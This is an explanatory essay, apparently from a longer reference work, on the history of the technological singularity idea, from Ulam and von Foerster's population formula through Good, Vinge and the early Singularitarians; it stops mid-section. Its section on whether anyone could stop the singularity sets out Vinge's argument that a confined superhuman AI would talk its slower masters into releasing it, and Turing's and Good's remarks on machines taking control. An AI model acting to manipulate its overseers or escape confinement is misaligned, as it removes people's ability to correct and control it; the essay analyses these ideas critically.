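# The technological singularity and the Singularitarians

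## What the word "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold after which greater-than-human intelligence changes civilisation in ways that people living before it cannot predict or control. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in this context in 1958, in a published recollection of his colleague John von Neumann. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made it a name for the threshold in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a bestselling book in 2005. By 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

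A claim about the singularity is hard to judge without knowing which meaning the speaker has in mind. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings then in circulation in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). A claim could turn out true in some of these senses and false in others. The word comes from mathematics and physics, and people who apply it to technology have borrowed from both.

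### The metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0. If x is the time left until some date, the formula gives an ordinary number on every day before the date and none on the day itself. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ulam's phrase was "some essential singularity", which is also a technical term. Near an essential singularity, a function does not settle on any value, even infinity. For example, sin(1/x) swings ever faster between −1 and 1 as x approaches zero. It is unclear whether Ulam or von Neumann meant anything so exact.

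In physics, the singularity lies inside a black hole, a region from which not even light escapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. Many physicists take its appearance in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a sign that the theory is failing there. The singularity is surrounded by a boundary called the event horizon, and whatever crosses it inward never comes back out.

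Futurists took the idea of growth with an end date from mathematics, and the idea of a future that nobody outside can see into from the black hole. In 1983 Vinge compared the singularity to something "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole", a line the futurist David Wood quotes in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. In a black hole, however, the horizon blocks the view, and the singularity lies somewhere behind it. On the standard definition, the horizon depends on the structure of spacetime as a whole, so a traveller falling through it could not tell from measurements nearby that she had crossed. If history has a horizon of this kind, people might pass it without noticing.

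### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many arguments about the singularity depend on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth, which look alike at first. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. Something that doubles every 16 years is 1,024 times its original size after 160 years and about a million times after 320, but it never becomes infinite. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, then 4, 2, 1 and so on, the total time approaches 32 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years.

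| Years elapsed | Size if every doubling takes 16 years | Size if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | no finite value |

The right-hand column follows the formula 32/(32 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed. Its feedback is stronger than the middle column's. In exponential growth the speed of growth is proportional to the size, but in this hyperbolic case it is proportional to the square of the size, so something twice as large grows four times as fast.

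Both are cases of the rule X′ = gX^φ, in which X is the size, X′ its speed of growth and g a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if growth starts at 4.3% a year, which corresponds to a 16-year doubling, and φ is 1.1, X reaches infinity after about 231 years. Sandberg says his most solid finding is that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth.

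Real quantities do not become infinite. World population once followed a hyperbola so closely that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper whose title gave the date of "doomsday" as Friday 13 November 2026. Since about 1970, growth has slowed and population has fallen below the curve. Sandberg thinks some people are wrong to dismiss the technological singularity altogether just because infinities are unphysical, and he seems to be right. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain infinities, which mark where the theories stop applying, and physicists still use the theories short of that point. A growth formula that reaches infinity in a given year is at best evidence that something has to change before then.

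### Intelligence that produces more intelligence

People usually expect such strong feedback in technology because intelligence produces technology, and technology might come to produce intelligence. A *superintelligence* is a mind of any kind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests a threshold of at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This assumes that one can compare intelligence across very different systems on a single scale, and Chalmers grants that someone might deny it. An *intelligence explosion* is the process that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines able to design better machines produce ever more capable ones in quick succession. It would be driven by *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system,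 or a line of systems, does the work that makes its successors more capable.

Recursive self-improvement does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. It explodes only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred.

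Chalmers separates this from what he calls a speed explosion, where machines get faster without necessarily getting more intelligent. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and machines of human ability then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Yudkowsky had published this sketch in 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on a mailing list that computer power is not the same as intelligence and that the doublings needed a more detailed argument. Yudkowsky (1998) later conceded that the sketch illustrated feedback rather than a plausible situation, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He also thought it was pessimistic because it left out gains in intelligence.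 Chalmers accepts that physics forbids the infinite version, but argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so even a process that stops at those limits could go far past us.

Sandberg summarises a more careful model, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In it, machines of roughly human ability join the community of computer scientists. The larger that community, the faster computing power gets cheaper, so more machines can be bought. With an initial doubling time of four years, the formula reaches infinity in under five years at one level of spending, in about eleven years at a tenth of that spending, and in a little over twenty-one at a hundredth, so cutting the budget by 99% delays the result by less than 17 years. These times are counted from when machines approach human ability, and the model does not predict when that will happen.

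Solomonoff's loop is also very smooth. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* breaks it into software, chip technology and chip production, which run at different speeds. Training a new AI model, for example, takes much less time than building a chip factory. An explosion might run on software alone, or might stall until AI had also improved the chips, or even the factories.

### Three meanings that people mix up

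Yudkowsky wrote the 2007 essay mainly to separate three ideas that people were conflating. For each, he gave a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, starts from the observation that technology helps create more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of this view is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. In one version of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, growth is double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Even this growth remains finite at every date, so Kurzweil's singularity, the best known, is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

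Vinge uses "singularity" to mean an *event horizon*, which Yudkowsky says is the word's original meaning. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by greater minds will differ in kind from anything we know. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you couldn't predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without playing chess at its level.

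Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the *intelligence explosion* school, which holds that minds smarter than ours would be better at making smarter minds, creating a feedback loop. In the strong version of this claim, the loop runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons and quickly produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

The core claims are reasonably compatible, but the strong ones contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make forecasts about 2099. This contradicts the event horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind greater than her own. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should be faster than the old curve predicts once machines are doing the work.

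The third clash is between the horizon and the explosion. If nothing beyond the horizon is predictable, then a rapid climb to superintelligence isn't either. This clash looks less serious than the others. A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can still sensibly bet that it will win. Wood makes much the same point with a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where the devastation is foreseeable even though the moment of the explosion is not. The defensible version of the horizon is probably that particulars can't be predicted, which leaves room for some predictions of the general direction.

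Sandberg kept these three as the major groupings, crediting the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998, and listed six other meanings. Two of these, technology that speeds its own development and the mere arrival of superintelligence, are closely related to the major three. Another is a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to single cells joining into animals. Another is a crisis that comes when a more complex and connected world brings increasing benefits but grows less stable. Sandberg also includes infinite progress, although he doubts that many people believe in it.

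The oddest definition places the singularity at the inflexion point, the middle of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. By that standard, the singularity may have already happened in some fields. David LePoire's fit to the history of physics puts the midpoint at 1925. Yudkowsky dismissed this definition because he could not see what followed from it.

Sandberg thinks that long historical series of population, output or inventions can provide evidence about accelerating change, but probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Even for acceleration, he distrusts curves drawn through major turning points, because people remember recent events more vividly and can easily pick the events that fit. One such equation, from Gerald Hawkins, converges on the year 2053 and is based on five data points. In 2009, Sandberg found a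 notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion would unfold, and he suspected that this was both the most important and the hardest problem in the field.

### What would count as crossing the threshold

From here on, "technological singularity" means the point after which greater-than-human intelligence changes civilisation beyond what people before it can predict or control. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) uses the term similarly, for an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation. The definition here is broader than that of Chalmers, who reserves the word for the intelligence explosion, and looser than that of Wood, who requires the change to take no more than about a decade. Nothing has to become infinite, but greater-than-human intelligence must cause the change. A boom that followed from cheap energy would not qualify, nor would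 a chess program that beats every human but leaves civilisation much as it was.

The evidence for a singularity depends on which meaning is used. For accelerating change, the evidence is statistical. Doubling times in output or technology would have to keep falling well below any on record, with greater-than-human intelligence causing the fall. Any exact date would be somewhat arbitrary, because a smooth curve has no abrupt change of direction. For the event horizon, informed forecasts would have to start failing in matters where they used to succeed, and the cause would have to be that minds beyond the forecasters' own were shaping events. Poor forecasts alone would prove little, since Sandberg notes that experts are usually weak at long-range forecasting anyway.

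An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to do the research that produces their successors, with each improvement leading to more than one other, until the process reached superintelligence. If automated research sped up progress for a few years and then levelled off, that would be recursive self-improvement without a singularity.

Singularitarians are futurists who expect this threshold and think people should act now to make the outcome good. The word arose among the Extropians, a circle of the late 1980s and 1990s devoted to improving human beings through technology. Yudkowsky narrowed it in 2000 to those who work to bring about a good singularity, and Kurzweil later broadened it to anyone who has reflected on what the singularity means for their own life. "Singulatarian" is an occasional variant spelling.

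## From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay, 1958 to 1993

The idea of a technological singularity grew out of two lines of thought that were at first largely separate. Some people thought human history was speeding up towards a break, while others thought machines would learn to think and then overtake their makers. Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas, briefly in 1983 and at length in 1993, and much of the later argument starts from his version.

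### Ulam's report of a conversation

John von Neumann died in February 1957, and the American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam to write about him. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. The published article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), mentions the singularity in one sentence. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

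The remark describes acceleration and a break, but it is hedged, since Ulam wrote only of an "appearance". He gave no date or mechanism, and he didn't say whether the break would be good or bad. He also didn't mention thinking machines, which is a little surprising because elsewhere in the article he described von Neumann's late work on computing, the nervous system and a general theory of automata. Von Neumann was as well placed as anyone to connect machine intelligence with the end of human affairs as we know them, but nothing in Ulam's sentence shows that he did.

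The word "singularity" may not have been von Neumann's. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's words in the preceding sentence, about how humanity might one day lose interest in science, but not around the remark about the singularity. Vinge later credited von Neumann with the term, perhaps correctly. Either way, the remark is weak evidence about the future. Ulam thought most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had been amazingly correct, but he also recalled that von Neumann had wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely soon after it.

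### An equation with a date in it

Two years later, in *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population that contained a mathematical singularity.

The usual population models assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people might be different because they can communicate. People form coalitions, and if the coalitions become strong enough, the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then have better living conditions, and each person's contribution to growth (births minus deaths) would rise as the population grew. If that contribution rises roughly in proportion to the population,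 growth is hyperbolic.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The paper probably gives an exact day because it is a Friday the 13th, even though the date has an uncertainty of plus or minus five and a half years.

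The fit was good, with a typical deviation of about 7% from the historical estimates across two thousand years that included several technological revolutions. The authors also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same method and the data of their day. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

| Year | Population from the formula | Yearly growth from the formula | Actual population |
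|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 14% | just under 8 billion |

For a while the population kept up with the formula. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that in 1994, halfway from publication to doomsday, it was slightly ahead. But growth was no longer accelerating as the formula required. The formula required growth of 3% a year in 1994, and actual growth was about half that, having peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s. The total was still on the curve only because it had run ahead earlier.

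The writer Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributes the failure to the breakdown of a loop in which more people produced more technology, which in turn supported more people. When population growth slowed in the 1960s, technology lost the growing supply of minds that had been speeding it up. Machinery partly made up for this, but it did not turn wealth into researchers as a growing population had. Alexander suggests that AI might, because money could then buy research directly. Economists have since built more careful models of this loop.

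The formula did not account for parents choosing to have fewer children. The authors did see smaller families as the solution, and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family at a little above two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The world average is now not far above that level, and government control is only one of many reasons.

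Friday 13 November 2026 has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The date alone is weak evidence against the formula, given the margin of error, but the population figures are much stronger evidence. Even with doomsday moved to 2032, the late end of the authors' range, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 15 billion people for 2020. It also fails for the distant past. The authors noted, apparently with some enjoyment, that it puts a population of one at 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

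Von Foerster and his colleagues used the word "singularity" for the date. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They attributed the singularity to ordinary people cooperating too well, not to an intelligence greater than human, so it was not a technological singularity in the sense used here.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

People were also speculating in the 1950s about machines overtaking them. The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He thought we should expect them to take control at some stage.

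Turing did not explain in that passage why the machines should keep improving. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him as a wartime codebreaker, supplied a reason. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, was mostly about whether machines could learn as brains do. Good distinguished ordinary learning, in which a system improves its way of pursuing an aim, from a further kind, in which it improves its way of improving. Late in the lecture he applied a similar idea to design. Once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and Good said that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

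The better-known version came in 1965, in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument takes up only a few lines and goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
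4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Much of the argument depends on the definition. A machine that is better than every person at everything is also better at designing machines, so that ability needs no separate proof. But the definition compares the machine with individuals. A large laboratory can do things that its cleverest member cannot, so a machine might surpass any one designer and still add only modestly to what the laboratory does.

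Machines that design better machines would also set off an explosion only if each improvement led, on average, to more than one other. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not show that this condition would be met, and he did not estimate how hard each further improvement would be.

Good did answer one objection. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical by itself, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost. His reply depends on this factor of two, for which he gave no calculation.

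The proviso about docility is odd. In 1959 Good had wanted people to give the machines the right aim, but in 1965 the machine itself was to explain how to control it. This helps only if the machine is already well disposed enough to answer honestly, and people would have to know that before they could rely on its answer. Quotations also tend to omit the proviso. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, for example, ends the sentence after "ever make", which makes a conditional promise unconditional.

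Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He tried, half seriously, to estimate its value. Someone had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

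I. J. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from reward and punishment, as a child does. This was close to the general approach that later worked best. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Until then, he thought, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working closely together, an idea that Vinge later took much further.

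### Vinge's first versions, 1983 and 1986

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He began publishing science fiction in 1965. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that things would be very different very soon after anyone produced an intelligence equal to a human's. He reasoned that the creative drive would no longer come from us, so what followed would be in some sense unknowable.

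Vinge put this idea into a 900-word opinion piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". He argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. Ulam's sentence had not included a cause. Vinge saw this cause as the difference between his view and von Neumann's, since both expected a situation that nobody could foresee.

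Much of Vinge's evidence in the *Omni* piece comes from his own trade, science fiction. He said the singularity already troubled some science-fiction writers because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. This is evidence about what novelists can imagine, and it is hard to know how much we can infer from it about what will happen.

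In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way to avoid describing the singularity, which by his own theory he couldn't describe. The characters skip a vast stretch of time inside stasis fields, which suspend time for whoever is in them, and come out to find the rest of humanity gone. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the book only implies that a singularity took place in the gap. This let Vinge write about life before the event and long after it.

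### The 1993 essay

Vinge made the full case at the end of March 1993, at a symposium in Ohio that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, begins with the prediction that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He listed four ways in which it might happen:

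- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- A large computer network, together with the people using it, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that one may reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they would tend to fail together if hardware stalled.

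Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. In a statement that Elon University reproduces on its page about him, he called his version "very narrow" compared with other apocalyptic visions of the time. He argued that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be a small leap to make smarter ones, and that this would end the human era.

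The size of the leap depends on what "smarter" means. Vinge called a mind of human quality that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". Faster hardware would be enough to turn a human-level machine into such a mind, so that leap looks small. "Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, and he found it hard to say what it would be like. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. Speeding up a human-level machine would therefore not obviously produce strong superhumanity, and Vinge didn't show that the leap to it is small.

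### The comparison with animals

Vinge thought the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, in which a population tries something in the real world and the failures die. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did this or that, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge argued that machines able to run such trials much faster still would be about as far ahead of us as we are of the animals. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

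This argument is persuasive about why thinking beats evolving, but it is weaker as a forecast. Humans have risen only once, so nobody can say how often an advantage in mental simulation has such effects. Faster thinking also doesn't always speed things up, because a faster thinker still has to wait for a crop to grow or a medical trial to finish unless it can simulate them accurately. Vinge admitted that when he tried to picture the world a month or two after the event, he had "only analogies to point to".

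As the singularity approached, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. He also expected new ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea had taken decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought the singularity would probably come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

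### Whether anyone could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a country that forbids such advances by law or custom merely ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought this would hold even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

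The argument is plausible for a country acting alone but weaker in Vinge's extreme case, where all governments fear the same thing. They would then have a strong reason to agree on limits and monitor each other, and the outcome would depend on how easily they could detect cheating. Vinge didn't discuss this. He concluded from the advantage of defecting that someone always will defect, which may be true, but he needed to show that no agreement could change that advantage.

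The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a different safeguard, building such machines but confining them, physically or by rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge considered this impractical. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's time is about 32 seconds of theirs. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of thinking, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. The argument requires only the weak kind of superhumanity, so it doesn't depend on anything mysterious. But it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on advice they have not fully understood.

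Vinge again pointed to competition in arguing against built-in rules, such as the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, and that people competing with each other would prefer the unrestricted models. He also rejected Good's view of the machine as something for people to use, saying it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

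Vinge allowed that the singularity might never come. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of machine minds, and they might be right. Or the brain might be far more powerful than people supposed. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubled every two years, closing the first gap would take about 20 years and the second about 66. If the singularity never came, Vinge expected progress in hardware to level off early in the 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing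 it. The result would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?".

### Advice on surviving it

The essay's subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but it contains less advice than this suggests. Vinge thought human extinction was possible, but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and pointed to the ways people treat animals. The new world might still use minds of about human ability as components in larger systems, and these might be the nearest thing left to human beings. Some might be so single-minded that we would regard them as mentally ill.

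Vinge thought preparation could influence how the singularity began. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote, and people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions. He added that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

Vinge examined at length one way to nudge the course of events, which was to make people more intelligent. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it was probably a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and adding to something that works is simpler than fully understanding and rebuilding it. It was also already happening, mostly unnoticed. He estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

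He had a list of projects, many of them modest:

- Tournaments should admit teams of humans and computers, as a way of finding out how to combine the two.
- Decision-support software should let the user guide the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Local networks should help groups to work better than their individual members, for instance by separating people's expertise from their egos.
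- Researchers should explore direct links to the nervous system. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus.

He also wanted people to treat the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought progress there was the fastest of anything on the list, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

Vinge had hoped that amplification would turn out to be clearly safer than AI, but by the end he no longer thought he could show it. He was sure only that people should consider these proposals and that they might provide more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a rather sinister elite. Humans have also evolved habits of deadly competition over millions of years, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge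 expected research on AI and research on amplification to help each other, so he did not propose cutting AI funding.

Chess later offered a small test of the idea. Teams of humans and computers competed from the late 1990s, and for some years a good human partner was a real advantage, but the human contributed less and less as the programs improved. One game can't settle the question for intelligence in general, but it suggests that amplification may be a stage, and in some fields a short one, on the way to machines that need no human partner.

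The best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and that those who stayed as they were would be treated kindly. The only ethical rule he could offer was one he remembered from Good, to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. Even the best case troubled him. A mind that lives for thousands of years has to keep growing or begin to repeat itself, and if it grows enough, it may have little sympathy left for the person it once was.

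### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, and a friend had teased him about it. So he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

As of December 2026, the window has four years left, and superhuman intelligence did not arrive before it opened. The thirty years in Vinge's opening prediction ran out in 2023, but that prediction was about having the means to create superhuman intelligence, and it is hard to say whether people have the means to do something until they have done it. Machines now outperform the best humans in a growing number of intellectual tasks, but none is generally accepted as surpassing them in all such tasks, and the human era hasn't ended.

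Vinge's reasons have held up unevenly. Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s, which he had named as a sign of failure. Individual processors stopped getting much faster around then, but manufacturers kept raising total computing power by running many processors side by side. He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, and to arrive only after the hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He seems to have misjudged which route would lead. The Internet has not become a superhuman intelligence, and links between brains and computers remain mostly medical. The machines that have come closest to his description came from straightforward AI research, though he had hoped that amplifying human intelligence might get there first.

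## The first Singularitarians, 1991 to 2004

Vinge had described the singularity as something that would probably happen whatever people did. The first people to organise as "Singularitarians" wanted to make it happen, and for several years they wanted it as soon as possible. Between 1999 and about 2001 they set out their aims in a mailing-list charter, a set of principles, a plan with a deadline and answers to common questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 when he started the mailing list, wrote most of these. He soon began to doubt that being intelligent would make a superintelligence good, which was the belief that had made speed look safe.

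### The Extropians and the word

The Singularitarians came out of the Extropians, who wanted to improve human beings through technology, an aim called transhumanism. The philosopher Max More helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the group later held much of its discussion on an email list. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), More defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, and warned that it was a metaphor, not a real force. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, lists some things Extropians favoured, including space development, AI, drugs to improve thinking, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

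A cover story in The Observer (1995) described extropianism as a mixture of free-market economics, science fiction and "assorted weird sciences". Extropians had their own T-shirts, a greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the sky. Some took new names. Max O'Connor became Max More, and another member went by Mark Plus. The circle later had considerable influence. A retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a double feature on the extropians*, lists Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler among its prominent members, along with three men suspected of inventing Bitcoin.

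Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in human history. The term described an opinion, so advocacy alone was enough to qualify. *Lexicon of Terms* also credits him with a word from August of that year for the economics of immortal existence.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. In September 1998, they and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea on the Extropians' mailing list for two weeks.

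In late 1996, Yudkowsky, then 17, was drafting a text to spread the idea of the singularity. He told the list that the goal was for it to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP". He asked for comments on the choice and order of the ideas, and emphatically not on the ideas themselves. He also wanted to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible because, he said, they were packaging the singularity and not "the cult phenomenon".

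When he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", and Plus agreed. He later wrote, "I define the term to involve activism," a remark that editors of the Alignment Forum reproduce. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that Kurzweil later used the word more loosely.

### A closed mailing list

On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a mailing list for Singularitarians that would open on Sunday 11 April. The charter gives the opening date as 11 March, apparently by mistake, since that was a Thursday. He had heard three complaints about the Extropians' list: people said too little about what to do now, nobody there had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor.

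The new list was for specific projects and immediate decisions on how to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky approved each member himself and hoped to attract Internet tycoons, AI researchers and science-fiction authors. He said openly that Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he would demand less dedication from the rich and would even admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Members had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them public.

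Yudkowsky also ruled out some topics, including whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could bring up ethics only briefly, to oppose a specific proposal or to suggest moral principles worth popularising. These limits are understandable on a list for getting things done, and people could still discuss the excluded topics among the Extropians. But the limits meant that members trying to build something that might end human history as we know it couldn't use the list to discuss whether they should build it.

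Yudkowsky also posted a fuller topic list, which included evidence about how people react to the singularity and a procedure for speaking as a group. Anyone who wanted to write "Singularitarians think" was supposed to hold a vote first and get at least 80% support. The ballot had to include the option that the subject was unsuitable for a consensus.

### Four principles that define a Singularitarian

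In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to say what the members of such a movement had in common. He dated the document 1 January 2000 and revised it in April 2001, so some passages may be later than the first date. In an earlier draft he had tried to write tests strict enough to apply even to a Singularitarian AI, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He kept four as definitions and added five principles that describe typical Singularitarians but that a person could reject and still count as one.

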